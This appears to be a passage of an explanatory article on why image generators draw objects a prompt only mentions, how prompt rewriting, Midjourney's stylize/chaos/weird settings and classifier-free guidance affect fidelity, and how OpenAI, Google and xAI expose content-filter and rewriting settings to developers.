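In an open diffusion model, a text encoder first turns the prompt into numbers. As the generator removes noise, each region of the picture uses the encoded words to varying degrees, known as attention weights. Huang and colleagues measured these weights in FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. For each prompt, they also wrote a control prompt in which the object was meant to appear. The control for the green vest was "His vest is green, and he holds a cucumber".

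If the models distinguished well between the two prompts, "cucumber" should receive much less attention in the original prompt, which only mentions it. On average, though, a word that was only mentioned received 83 to 90 percent of the attention it received when the prompt requested the object. The words that should have kept the object out of the picture, such as "no", "like" and "hidden", received only 60 to 76 percent as much attention as an ordinary word.

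Over-realization was also more common when the object's word received a larger share of attention. In FLUX.1-dev, the rate rose from 44 percent in the lowest attention band to 77 percent in the highest. This is a correlation, and the higher attention could partly be a result of the object appearing, since the word "cucumber" may receive more attention from a region where a cucumber is already taking shape.

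The text encoder does not seem to be the main problem, at least for three of the four situations. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell, from the encoding of the object's word alone, whether the prompt requested the object or only mentioned it. It was right 81 to 100 percent of the time for negation, imagination and figures of speech. The information therefore reaches the generator, which makes little use of it. This fits with Elfatairy and colleagues' finding that replacing the text encoder of the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one designed to handle negation raised accuracy on their benchmark only from 14.5 to 14.9 percent.

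The classifier was right only 53 to 62 percent of the time for hidden things, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The fact that a drawer is closed may never reach the generator in a usable form.

### Why common scores miss the error

Developers often compare image models with CLIPScore, which measures how close CLIP's encoding of a picture is to its encoding of the prompt. A tiger in the picture matches the word "tiger" in the prompt, even when the prompt asks for no tiger. For OverReal's negation prompts, pictures with the forbidden object had an average CLIPScore of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for pictures without it.

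Huang and colleagues also compared pairs of pictures from the same prompt and model, where one seed gave an over-realized picture and the other a correct one. CLIPScore was higher for the over-realized picture in 64 percent of pairs. PickScore and HPSv2, two scores designed to predict which pictures people prefer, were higher for it about as often. This pattern came from the disruptive cases; in the silent ones, all three scores were higher for the over-realized picture about half the time.

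VQAScore, which uses a model that answers questions about pictures, favoured the correct picture in 95 percent of negation pairs, but in 75 percent of figurative pairs it favoured the picture that showed the figure of speech literally. Ratings by Claude Opus 5 favoured the correct picture in 88 percent of all pairs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the same model had decided which pictures were correct.

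Checklists have the same weakness when a program writes the questions from the prompt. For "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up", a natural question is whether the picture shows a dragon. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write and answer such questions for 200 pictures from figurative prompts. It gave 168 of them a perfect score, and the scores had almost no correlation with whether the picture handled the comparison correctly. A developer relying on these tests could easily choose a model that over-realizes more.

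### What rewriting changes

Since the proprietary systems rewrite prompts, their advantage on negation could come from the rewriter, the generator or both. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of rewriting by giving the five open models prompts rewritten by Qwen-Image's own rewriter and by Ideogram's Magic Prompt. Excluding prompts about hidden things, the over-realization rate fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of generator, rewriter and situation. The exception was Qwen-Image with its own rewriter, where the rate on negation prompts rose from 64 to 81 percent.

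When a prompt said an object was absent, Ideogram's rewriter usually deleted the object from the prompt, while Qwen's restated its absence, with sentences such as "No toilet is visible in the frame". Deletion worked far better. Across all situations, the object was wrongly drawn in 2 percent of pictures when the rewritten prompt no longer mentioned it, and in 38 percent when the prompt excluded it. The rate was 60 percent when the rewritten prompt still mentioned the object without excluding it or asking for it.

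This complicates the advice that a rewriter should preserve everything the user wrote, because if the rewriter keeps "as fierce as a tiger", the generator may draw a tiger.

Rewriting the prompts did not help with hidden objects. Qwen's rewriter raised the rate at which all five generators drew them, to between 84 and 91 percent, and Ideogram's changed it by at most a few points. Both rewriters kept the hidden object in nearly every prompt and described it as visible in about half, for instance through a gap in the lid.

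### Details the prompt implies but does not name

Generators also have the opposite problem when a picture needs something the prompt doesn't name. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew a cherry tree in winter with spring blossoms instead of bare branches. Asked for an unused firecracker, models drew a lit or exploding one. FLUX.1-schnell drew a maple tree in spring with autumn leaves.

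Rewriting helps considerably here because the rewriter can add the missing words. On five benchmarks of such prompts, a large rewriter raised the share of requirements met by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures from 37.7 to 50.8 percent. On prompts that only needed more detail, the gain was under three points. Newer models also improved, with Qwen-Image-2.1 rising from 42.0 to 61.6 percent and FLUX.2-klein from 47.4 to 61.8 percent.

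The large rewriter made each picture take 64 percent longer to generate, so the researchers tried to build its effect into the text encoder. They trained the encoder to make the plain prompt steer the generator much as the rewritten one did, and gave it extra positions for the words the rewriter would have added, such as "bare" and "snow-covered". Generation then took only about 1 percent longer, and the score rose to 43.0 percent, a gain 41 percent as large as the rewriter's. The generator evidently used the extra positions, because filling them with content from a different prompt made the results worse than leaving them untrained.

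Some prompts combine both difficulties. Even with the trained encoder, the generator drew a bridge for "cross that bridge when we come to it". A correct picture would leave out the bridge and show someone putting off a decision, which the prompt does not describe.

### Changing the wording

The best-supported advice is to leave out the word for anything that should not appear. For example, "The coach looks fierce, with a hard stare" describes the coach without using the word "tiger". The evidence is indirect because the 2 percent figure comes from prompts that a language model had also changed in other ways, but the difference from the other treatments is large.

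Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation best practices* similarly advises users to describe what they want instead of what they don't. It suggests replacing "no cars" with "an empty, deserted street with no signs of traffic", which still contains a negation. Another Google Cloud guide shortens this to "empty street", which fits the OverReal results better. Some systems have a separate field for unwanted content, which keeps the word out of the main prompt. Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt* describes the one for its Imagen models.

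Whether an explicit ban works depends on the model. Huang and colleagues added the sentence "No {target} should appear in the image", where {target} is the object's name, to prompts about imagination and figures of speech. With GPT-Image-1.5, the object's appearance rate fell from 89 to 14 percent for imagination and from 57 to 8 percent for figures of speech. With the five open models, the rate barely changed for imagination and rose from 54 to 66 percent for figures of speech. GPT-Image-1.5 was the only proprietary system tested, so its result may not carry over to others.

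Users who want to keep a comparison in a prompt can explain its role. Ma and colleagues had a language model identify which word was only a comparison, then tell the generator to keep the real subject, leave out the other object and express its qualities through features such as colour. For the wine-like sunset, this meant a crimson glow and no glass. The average grade for avoiding the unwanted object rose by 1.08 points on the 0-to-3 scale, and all five models improved, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Grok Imagine. A general warning against adding unsupported content had almost no effect on that grade.

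The gains from rewriting suggest that it helps to spell out how an implied detail looks, for example by adding "bare branches covered in snow" to "winter". When an object is hidden, it is probably safest to describe only what is visible, such as a closed drawer, without mentioning the object inside.

These methods all require the user to guess which word will cause trouble. One trial prompt compared a student's wandering attention in an afternoon lecture to "a leaf in the wind". Gemini drew leaves drifting past the window, which a careful user might have foreseen. It also drew the student facing the camera instead of the lecturer, and no single word in the prompt explains that.

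## Midjourney: settings that let the picture stray from the prompt

Developers try to stop image generators from drawing a tiger just because the prompt used the word. Midjourney, a subscription image generator available on its website and through the chat service Discord, also offers departures from the prompt as a feature. Users can raise several settings to give the generator more freedom, but the company warns that the picture may then match their words less closely.

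The current model, V8.2, became the default on 24 July 2026 and kept the settings of V8.1, according to the independent *Midjourney 8.2 Guide* (2026). Users can change settings on the website or type them after the prompt. For example, `--s 250` sets stylize to 250.

| Setting | Typed as | Range | Value if the user changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylize | `--s` | 0 to 1000 | 100 |
| Chaos (Variety on the website) | `--c` | 0 to 100 | 0 |
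| Weird | `--w` | 0 to 3000 | 0 |
| Raw | `--raw` | On or off | Off |
| Personalization | `--p` | No scale of its own | The user adds it to a prompt or switches it on in the settings |

### What each setting does

Midjourney's *Stylize* describes the stylize setting as a slider for the amount of "artistic creativity" in the picture. At low values the model follows the prompt closely. At high values it interprets the idea more freely, and the picture may look more interesting but "could stray from the exact details of your prompt".

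Midjourney normally makes four pictures per prompt, and the chaos setting controls how much they differ. Midjourney's *Chaos / Variety* warns that high values can also make the pictures follow the prompt less closely, with "unpredictable results". A user who raises chaos only to get four different compositions may therefore lose some of what they asked for.

The Weird setting makes pictures "quirky and unconventional". Midjourney's *Weird* describes the setting as experimental and warns that what counts as weird may change over time, so a value of 500 may produce a different kind of oddity next year. The setting is also not fully compatible with seeds, which makes it harder to reproduce a strange picture or to tell how much of the strangeness came from the setting.

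Raw mode, by contrast, reduces the styling that Midjourney adds to every picture in standard mode. Midjourney's *Raw* compares switching to it with turning off an "auto-pilot". Simple prompts then often give more realistic, photo-like pictures. This photo-like look is still a kind of default, since someone who types "a cat" has asked for neither a photograph nor a painting.

Personalization adapts Midjourney's pictures to the user's own taste. When the company introduced the feature, it explained that prompts leave many things undefined, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. Until then, the model had filled these gaps in ways that broadly reflected the Midjourney community's preferences, including its biases. Users build a personal profile by rating pictures on the website. In a later update, Midjourney put the minimum at 40 ratings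 and expected a profile to be fairly stable by 200. Users can also apply someone else's profile by typing its code.

A profile reflects what someone likes in general, which may not suit a particular prompt. If a user has rated many dark, misty forests highly, their profile might make a child's birthday card gloomy, even though they didn't ask for that in the prompt.

These five settings affect how a picture looks and how the model interprets the prompt. Midjourney does not present any of them as a way to change which content it permits.

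### The documentation's examples at low and high values

An older Midjourney page, written for the V6 model, shows pictures made from the prompt "child's drawing of a cat" at several stylize values, starting at 0. Midjourney describes pictures made at low values as close to the prompt but less artistic, and those made at high values as very artistic but less connected to the prompt.

The conflict is unusually sharp with this prompt, because people recognise a child's drawing partly by its lack of artistic skill. A high value that gives the cat richer colours and a better composition does what Midjourney designed the setting to do, but if the picture no longer looks as though a child drew it, it doesn't meet half of the request. The two effects are hard to separate, since every improvement in the drawing skill makes the supposed artist seem older. The prompt left the cat's colour and the background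 open, so no choice of either would contradict it.

When a prompt doesn't specify a style, stylize has fewer instructions to override. Midjourney's *Personalization*, also from the V6 period, shows "a cat in a field of poppies" with a personal profile at stylize values of 50 and 800. With personalization on, stylize controls how strongly the profile affects the picture, so the cat at 800 should reflect the user's taste much more than the cat at 50. A change in colour or painting style would be intended here, but replacing the poppies with tulips would not.

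Midjourney's *Chaos*, from an older edition of the documentation, uses the example of a silver seashell with pink and green accents. At a chaos value of 0, the four pictures are similar, and at 10 they vary slightly. High values bring "more unusual and unexpected results and compositions". Someone who raises chaos presumably wants shells of different shapes, seen from different angles. A shell without any green would depart from the prompt, but Midjourney's warning about unexpected results covers that too.

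The Decoder's *Midjourney generates weird images now and can run a lot faster* (2023) compared the lowest and highest values of the weird setting, using the prompt "the metaverse, a red-bearded guy, very chunky". At zero, Midjourney gave an attractive, safe picture that showed little beyond what the prompt described. At the maximum, the pictures were looser interpretations of the prompt. An older edition of Midjourney's *Weird* suggested starting lower, at 250 or 500, and adjusting from there, because the best value depends on the prompt.

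An informal test of stylize in Midlibrary's *Midjourney V6 In-Depth Review Part 3 Parameters* supports the company's warning. The reviewer ran a fairly complex prompt at different values with the same seed. Near the top of the range, V6 began to lose "the essence of the prompt" in favour of beauty. The reviewer also found V6 more sensitive to the setting than the previous model, so the same number can have a different effect after an update. These few examples, judged by eye, show that a high value can make the picture lose part of the prompt, but not how often that happens or at what value it usually begins.

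### What is on unless the user turns it off

Chaos and weird have no effect until the user raises them, but Midjourney's standard styling is on by default, with stylize set to 100. A user who types only "a cat in a field of poppies" therefore gets a picture that Midjourney has styled, much as developers who used DALL·E 3 got the "vivid" style unless they chose "natural". For users who want V8.1 to follow the prompt even more closely, Midjourney's *Version* recommends turning on Raw, which is off by default.

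Personalization is a less clear case. Midjourney required users to unlock a global profile before they could use V8.1, and its *Using the Website* lists the global V7 profile as compatible with V8.2. However, users can have a profile without applying it to every prompt. The V6 instructions were to add `--p` or switch personalization on in the settings, and users can also select one or more profiles as their default.

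Saved settings can also cause unexpected pictures. Midjourney lets users save values for stylize, chaos, weird and Raw, which then apply to all future prompts. In September 2026 it also began offering separate defaults for individual folders on its test website. Someone who saved a high weird value for one project and forgot about it could get odd pictures from an ordinary prompt weeks later, so it makes sense to check the saved settings before rewording the prompt.

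A new model can change the pictures people get by default even if every default setting stays the same. Midjourney promised that *Version 8.2* would produce pictures that are "more creative, bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh". If so, the same prompt at stylize 100 may have produced a noticeably bolder picture after 24 July than before. Users can return to the earlier model by adding `--v 8.1`. Midjourney's anime model changed in the opposite direction in January 2026. Niji 7 takes prompts more literally than its predecessor, and Midjourney warns that broad or "vibey" prompts may not work as they did before.

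Midjourney is also testing a way to correct departures from the prompt. Since 8 October, users of the test website have been able to rerun a V8.2 picture in "Thinking Mode". The *Midjourney 8.2 Guide* explains that the system checks the finished picture for places where it missed the prompt, such as wrong objects, layout, anatomy or text, and then generates a new one. Colour and mood are not on that list, so the feature seems aimed more at mistakes than at styling. It might still undo some departures that the user invited, since a high chaos value is likely to produce unusual layouts.

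### Guidance: a similar control with a known formula

Midjourney's documentation explains how the settings change a picture but not the calculations behind them. Guidance, which many openly available diffusion models let users set directly, is the best understood control over how closely a picture follows its prompt.

With guidance, the model estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it. The program then combines the two estimates:

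e = e_u + w(e_c − e_u)

- e_u is the noise estimate without the prompt (the "unconditional" estimate).
- e_c is the estimate with the prompt (the "conditional" one).
- w is the guidance value.
- e is the combined estimate, which the program uses to remove noise.

The difference e_c − e_u is the change that the prompt makes to the estimate, and w multiplies that change. Each estimate is a long list of numbers, one for every value in the encoded picture. Suppose that for one of these values e_u is 0.2 and e_c is 0.5, so that the prompt raises the estimate by 0.3:

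| Guidance | Calculation | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.2 + 0 × 0.3 | 0.2 |
| w = 1 | 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 | 0.5 |
| w = 7.5 | 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 | 2.45 |

At a guidance scale of 0, the program ignores the prompt, and at 1 it uses the model's ordinary estimate for that prompt. At 7.5, a common default in programs that run Stable Diffusion, it moves the estimate in the same direction as the prompt does, but seven and a half times as far.

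The same formula can push a picture away from something. Many programs with a separate field for unwanted content use that text in place of the empty prompt. If the text is "cars", e_u becomes the estimate for "cars", and each step moves the picture towards the main prompt and away from cars.

### Why strong guidance reduces variety

Guidance changes which pictures are likely to appear. Approximately, the chance of getting a picture x for a prompt c is proportional to

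p(x) · p(c | x)^w

where p(x) is how common such a picture is when there is no prompt, and p(c | x) is how likely the prompt is as a description of it.

Suppose that, given Midjourney's prompt about the cat and the poppies, a model could draw the cat in full view or half hidden by flowers. Suppose also that both kinds of picture are equally common without a prompt, and that the prompt is 1.5 times as likely to describe the first kind. With w = 1, the cat would be in full view in 60 percent of the pictures. With w = 7.5, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 1.5^7.5, or about 21 to 1, and the share to about 95 percent. Strong guidance would almost eliminate the half-hidden cat, which also fits the prompt, because it fits slightly less well.

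Low guidance keeps more of these less typical pictures, along with some that barely match the prompt. At w = 0, the picture may not include a cat. Strong guidance makes the cat and the poppies more likely to appear together, but it also makes the pictures more alike.

Very high values can also damage the picture. The formula from the first section, z_t = α_t z_0 + σ_t ε, can be rearranged to show what finished value a noise estimate implies:

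z_0 = (z_t − σ_t e) / α_t

In a model that works directly on brightness, −1 could represent black and 1 white. If the current noisy value z_t is 0.4, α_t is 0.6 and σ_t is 0.8, the estimates in the table imply a brightness of 0.4 without the prompt and 0 with ordinary use of the prompt, both shades of grey. With w = 7.5, the implied brightness is −2.6, which is much darker than black and so cannot be displayed. Later steps may correct some of this, and programs can cut off values outside the permitted range. But when many values overshoot, the picture can have harsh contrast, oversaturated colours and distorted details.

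### Measurements of the trade-off

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced this method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training, they sometimes withheld the picture's description, so a single network learned to make both estimates. The descriptions were category labels, such as a breed of dog, instead of written prompts.

They used two scores, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Inception Score. FID compares a large set of generated pictures with real ones and rises if the generated pictures look unrealistic or lack variety, so lower is better. The Inception Score rises mainly when an image classifier can confidently recognise the subject of each picture, so higher is better.

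On pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, the best FID was 1.55, at a guidance value equivalent to w = 1.1 in the formula above. The Inception Score there was about 66. At the equivalent of w = 5, the Inception Score rose to about 260, but FID worsened to about 26. Individual pictures had become easier to recognise, but the set as a whole looked much less like the real one. FID measures realism and variety together, so a worse score could reflect a loss of either. Ho and Salimans also saw that the pictures were less varied and had more saturated colours.

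*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent evidence of a similar trade-off between models. It separately tested whether a model varies the details a prompt leaves open, called default-mode diversity, and whether it can produce a particular detail when the prompt asks for it. Among widely used models with between 1.5 billion and 8.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), the larger ones were better at producing requested details but varied the unrequested ones less.

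Guidance may not be responsible for that pattern, because models of different sizes also differ in their training. For one model, the researchers found a correlation of 0.85 between the variety in its training pictures and the variety in its default output. A user who gets the same sort of cat every time may be seeing the effect of the training data, in which case lowering guidance would only partly help.

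### How far the comparison with Midjourney goes

Midjourney does not publish how its settings work internally, so guidance can illustrate the trade-off they involve but not explain how they work. Raising guidance makes a picture follow the prompt more closely, while raising stylize lets it stray.

High stylize and low guidance have different effects. Weak guidance tends to produce less clearly defined pictures, whereas Midjourney promises more artistic ones at high stylize. Chaos looks more like weak guidance, since it both increases variety and loosens the match with the prompt. Midjourney could achieve that either by weakening guidance or by slightly altering the prompt for each of the four pictures, and the results might look much the same to the user. Weird is even harder to relate to guidance, because nothing in the guidance formula measures how unusual a picture is.

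## Developer settings that turn off rewriting or relax content filters

Midjourney's settings change how a picture looks and how freely the model interprets the prompt. Developers who build an image generator into their own software can sometimes change whether a language model rewrites the prompt and how strictly the provider filters prompts and pictures. Their program sends these settings with each request through the provider's API. Someone making a birthday card in an app usually can't tell which filter level the app's developer chose.

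OpenAI has one filter setting for its image models, while Google has several, split between two model families. Google's *Generate images using text prompts with Imagen on Vertex AI* covers the older family, Imagen, and its *Safety settings* covers Gemini, whose image models are nicknamed Nano Banana.

| Setting | Default | Loosest value | Effect, according to the provider | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
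| OpenAI: `moderation` | `auto` | `low` | Less restrictive filtering | Content against OpenAI's policy, with no list for each level |
| OpenAI: rewriting by a chat model | On in the Responses API | No switch, but developers can use the Image API instead | Rewriting improves performance, and the response includes the new prompt | Not a filter |
| Imagen: `enhancePrompt` | `true` | `false` | Turning it off may affect quality and how well the picture follows the prompt. When it is on, the response includes the new prompt | Not a filter |
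| Imagen: `personGeneration` | `allow_all` for Imagen 4, `allow_adult` for most other models | `allow_all` | Allows adults and minors, adults only, or nobody | No separate list |
| Imagen: `safetySetting` | `block_medium_and_above` | `block_only_high` | Fewer blocked requests, possibly more objectionable pictures | No list for each level |
| Gemini: `safety_settings` | `off` | `off` | Blocks content above a chosen probability of being unsafe | Core harms, such as content that endangers children |
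| Gemini on Google Cloud: `personGeneration` | Unspecified, so the model decides | `ALLOW_ALL` | Allows adults and children, adults only, or nobody | No separate list |

### OpenAI: one filter setting and two routes

At first, the `moderation` setting worked only with gpt-image-1. OpenAI shut that model down on 23 October 2026 but kept the setting for its successors. OpenAI filters all prompts and pictures at both the default level and `low`, and does not list the categories that `low` relaxes. It describes the default as standard filtering of "certain categories of potentially age-inappropriate content". This suggests that the levels differ mostly in how they treat material unsuitable for children, such as gore, but a developer would have to test this.

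Whether a prompt is rewritten depends on which of OpenAI's two APIs for image generation the developer uses. In the Responses API, which is designed for conversations, a chat model automatically revises the prompt, and the developer receives the new version in the `revised_prompt` field. In the Image API, the developer sends the prompt directly to a chosen image model. OpenAI describes no revision by a chat model in the Image API, so using it is the closest a developer can get to turning rewriting off.

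Even with rewriting turned off, the image model may draw things the prompt doesn't mention. For instance, OpenAI points out a crown on the trophy in its paper-cut football scene at low complexity, and a laurel wreath and shirt crests at medium. The prompt mentions none of these.

### Google: Imagen's settings and what replaced them

Google says Imagen's rewriter produces pictures that "better reflect the original prompt's intent". In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, DALL·E 3's rewriting made pictures reflect people's intent less well when they were trying to copy a particular picture. Imagen's rewriter may be better, or Google may have had vaguer prompts in mind.

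Developers could check the effect of rewriting themselves, because Google also let them fix the seed if they turned off the invisible watermark. They could run one prompt twice with the same seed, once with rewriting and once without, and read the rewritten text. Any difference between the pictures would then come from the rewriting rather than chance.

The setting for people could hide some unexpected pictures from users. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* lists an error code for finished pictures that show a person or face when the developer's settings don't allow one. Suppose a developer has chosen `dont_allow` and a user asks for a market street at noon. If the model adds a shopper the prompt didn't mention, the filter can block the picture, so the user finds a picture missing and never sees the shopper.

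If a developer asks for four pictures and the filter blocks two, the response may contain only the other two, with no explanation. A setting called `includeRaiReason` adds the reason. The Imagen guide lists this setting as on by default, but according to the responsible AI page, developers who leave it out get no reason.

All of these Imagen settings were still documented in December 2026, but the models have probably been shut down. Google announced in *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* that it would shut down every Imagen model as early as 17 August. In *Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 publisher models return 404*, a user of Google's developer forum reported that a new project could reach Gemini's image generator but none of the Imagen models. That fits a shutdown, although Google might have closed the models to new projects first.

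Some Imagen settings have no direct replacement in Gemini's image models. According to the migration guide, these models always add a watermark and have no field for listing unwanted content, though later versions of Imagen had already dropped that field. The guide's list of settings to convert does not include `enhancePrompt`. It marks `personGeneration` as unsupported because Gemini's image models allow people by default.

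Google's *Vertex AI V1 API*, a reference for Google Cloud customers, nevertheless lists a setting of that name for pictures. If the developer leaves it unspecified, the model determines whether to draw people. There is also a separate setting for celebrities, but the general setting for people overrides it. The two documents probably differ because Google Cloud offers controls that the app-building tools covered by the migration guide do not. A developer who relied on `dont_allow` would need to check whether the app uses Google Cloud or those tools.

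Google now leaves the adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so developers can tighten them but can't loosen them further. Google cites "the model's inherent safety", meaning that it expects the model itself to handle most cases. The page that gives this reason covers Gemini in general and doesn't discuss pictures separately. Some protections remain even when the adjustable filters are off. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that developers can't unblock.

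When a developer turns the filters on, the Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. With `block_only_high`, the filter could therefore block the first sentence and allow the second.

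On Google Cloud, by contrast, the default method uses both probability and severity, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. The same prompt at the same filter level might therefore pass on one Google service and be blocked on the other.

### The same model through another company

Many developers reach image models through an intermediary, which decides which settings to pass on. ZenMux's *Generate images* documents a single `enhance_prompt` switch for Black Forest Labs' Flux, Tencent's Hunyuan and Alibaba's Tongyi Wanxiang, but the entry does not give the default. The effect of such a switch depends on the rewriter behind it. Ideogram's Magic Prompt and Qwen-Image's rewriter, for example, handle excluded objects differently. For Google's Imagen, ZenMux lists only `dont_allow` and `allow_adult`, so its customers have fewer documented choices than Google's own.

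Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Image* lists settings for the shape, resolution, quality and number of pictures, but none for changing the filter level or turning rewriting on or off. It also lists none of the presets from xAI's consumer app.

### One prompt in ChatGPT and through the API

OpenAI's prompt about the cat, the otter and the orange scarf can produce different pictures depending on where it is sent. In the Image API, the image model determines which animal wears the scarf, whereas in the Responses API the chat model determines this beforehand. ChatGPT works more like the Responses API, but its chat model may also use the rest of the conversation and any instructions the user has saved.

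The difference is greater for follow-up requests. OpenAI follows the first picture with the request "Now make it look realistic". In a conversation, the chat model has access to the earlier picture and can either edit it or start again. A new prompt sent to the Image API with only those five words doesn't mention the cat, otter or scarf, so the developer has to include the picture for editing or describe the whole scene again.

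ChatGPT may also revise its own pictures. Users in *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, saw it show a picture and then replace it with an edited version. One user found that this happened when ChatGPT was reasoning but apparently not in instant mode. The user mentioned ChatGPT removing extra text that the prompt had ruled out, and a revision could remove an unwanted road sign in the same way. It could also make the picture worse, as the same user thought one of the edits did. A program that makes a single request to the Image API gets the first picture, unless its developer adds a similar check.

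The two routes may also use different models. API developers name the model they want, such as the faster Flare or the more precise Sunburst. A participant in the thread believed ChatGPT uses Flare for most requests and switches to Sunburst for complex ones. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes no such rule, so this is a guess. Even with the same model and text, the pictures would still differ by chance.

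Developers have also reported that the API blocks pictures that ChatGPT makes. In *API Issue*, another thread on the forum, one developer asked GPT-Image-2 for six pictures of a goth-themed aerobics show with presenters in leotards. The prompt included the word "non-sexual", and the filter was set to `low`. The API returned only an error, which showed a block at the output stage in the category "sexual". The same prompt produced a picture in ChatGPT. Another developer had trouble with prompts about a woman getting ready for a party and two women whispering secrets, though a third, who used only the API, had not seen the problem.

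The first developer concluded that OpenAI filters the API more strictly than ChatGPT. That's plausible, but the chat model might also have rewritten the prompt into one that produced a tamer picture. When the developer had a language model rewrite the prompt for the API, the filter still blocked the result. This counts somewhat against the rewriting explanation, although ChatGPT's own rewrite could have been different. These are a few complaints from people annoyed enough to post, so they can't show how often either the API or ChatGPT blocks a prompt that the other accepts.

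A filter on finished pictures checks whatever the model added as well as what the user asked for. In the thread about Images 2.5, a user asked for an elegant creature, part human and part snake. The prompt did not specify a female creature, but ChatGPT drew a woman in what the user described as "bikini and bling". OpenAI saw a similar tendency to sexualise people in early versions of DALL·E 3. If a model sexualises a picture of two women whispering secrets, blocking the picture may be correct even though the user's request was innocent. Relaxing the filter would then show the user the unrequested content without stopping the model from adding it.

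### How much the documentation explains

OpenAI's guide to GPT-Image-2.6 is the most useful page for a developer because it shows one prompt at all three complexity levels and describes the differences. According to the guide, developers can expect little change when the prompt already specifies the layout, text and style. The guide has only one picture per level, but the comparison still gives a developer an idea of what to look for.

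Google's Imagen guide indicates that turning off `enhancePrompt` may affect picture quality, and that choosing `block_only_high` leads to fewer blocks and possibly more objectionable pictures. The guide gives no examples or rates, so "might increase objectionable content" could mean one extra picture in a hundred or one in a million. The responsible AI page adds that Imagen can produce offensive or contextually wrong pictures, but does not link that warning to a particular setting. It also tells customers to ask their account team for the ability to change a filter threshold, whereas the Imagen guide lists `safetySetting` as an ordinary optional field.

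OpenAI describes `low` in much less detail. In its API reference, it repeats the phrase "less restrictive filtering" without saying what might appear in the pictures. The error messages are more informative, but developers get one only when the filter has blocked something. The documented response has no marker for a picture that `low` allowed but `auto` would have blocked.

Some reference pages give little more than a setting's name. One of Google's describes `enhancePrompt` as "Whether to use the new prompt rewriting logic". A developer who starts from that page would have to find the Imagen guide or use trial and error to learn what the logic does to a prompt.

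### The case for and against looser filters

The main argument for looser filters is that one level can't suit every product. Google gives the example of a video game developer who may want to allow more dangerous content in the dialogue. Among image products, a publisher of anatomy books needs drawings of naked bodies, and a museum may need a battle scene with wounded soldiers. Imagen's filters already made some allowance for medicine, because Google gave content a "health" score but did not block anything based on it. The filters for nudity or violence could still have blocked a surgical drawing.

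Developers also complain about blocks that seem plainly wrong. In a post titled *DALL-E API*, a developer objected to refusals of innocent-looking prompts such as "Angry teddy bears attack!" and noted that OpenAI's DALL·E models had no `low` setting. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer had already chosen the loosest filter level and allowed adults. A prompt for a dog walking in a sunny park worked, but adding a man in a jogging suit led to a refusal. This suggests that a looser filter level doesn't always help, perhaps because a separate check for people or children caused the block. The same developer warned that customers will rewrite a prompt "at most once" before giving up.

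Commercial pressure probably plays a part too. When OpenAI relaxed its rules for GPT-4o's images, its employee Joanne Jang presented the change as a development in the company's thinking. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that more permissive competitors such as xAI, and political pressure in the United States, had also contributed. These motives are compatible, since a company can lose customers over blocks that it also believes are wrong.

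Google warns that Imagen's loosest filter level may produce more objectionable pictures. The person who chooses the level is often not the one who sees the pictures. For example, a developer might select `low` to stop wrongful blocks in an app for illustrators, then reuse the code in an app for schools without changing the setting, so pupils would get the same loose filter.

Looser filters also leave more of the checking to developers. Google advises them to test for safety, ask users for feedback and monitor content, which is easier for a large company than for one person. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers send a disguised identifier for each end user, presumably so that it can trace misuse to an individual.

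A relaxed setting is easiest to justify when the developer knows the audience and reviews the pictures before anyone else sees them, as the anatomy publisher would. It is much harder to justify for a public app that shows every picture immediately. Providers could make the choice easier by testing each filter level on the same set of ordinary prompts and publishing how many harmless pictures it blocks and how many objectionable ones it lets through.

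## Grok Imagine: the Normal, Fun and Spicy presets

A developer who wants a looser filter has to find the setting in the documentation and write it into a program. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, offered something similar as a button in its phone app. The app's new feature, Grok Imagine, made pictures from text and turned them into short videos. To make a video, the user chose one of four presets: Custom, Normal, Fun or Spicy. Spicy features in two lawsuits that American states filed in November 2026.

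At launch, Grok Imagine was for paying subscribers, according to Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'*. Users first described a picture, which could look like a photograph, an animation or anime, and then had Grok animate it for up to 15 seconds, because the tool could not make a video from text alone.

A still picture shows what people look like and where they are, but not what they do next. A singer on a stage might wave, start a song or walk off. With Custom, the user presumably described the movement. The other presets needed no description, so xAI's system had to supply the movement itself. Someone who pressed Fun specified only a mood. Developers have to be more specific. In an example from xAI's *Video Overview*, part of its developer documentation, a picture of a waterfall comes with the instruction "Make the water crash down and slowly pan out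 the camera".

### What xAI published about the presets

xAI's acceptable use policies, consumer FAQ and video documentation don't define any of the four presets. The nearest thing to an explanation of Fun concerns conversation. In the FAQ, dated May 2025, xAI (2025) told users that they could ask the chatbot to be "fun" and get jokes in the manner of "your funny uncle who juggles at the dinner table". Imagine did not exist yet, and the FAQ does not mention video generation. The Fun preset may well add comic movement, but that is a guess from its name. Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Video*, a page for developers who rent the model through Cloudflare, lists "normal, fun, custom" as creative modes and explains none of them. If Fun makes a grandfather in a family portrait start juggling, his family can't look up whether it was supposed to.

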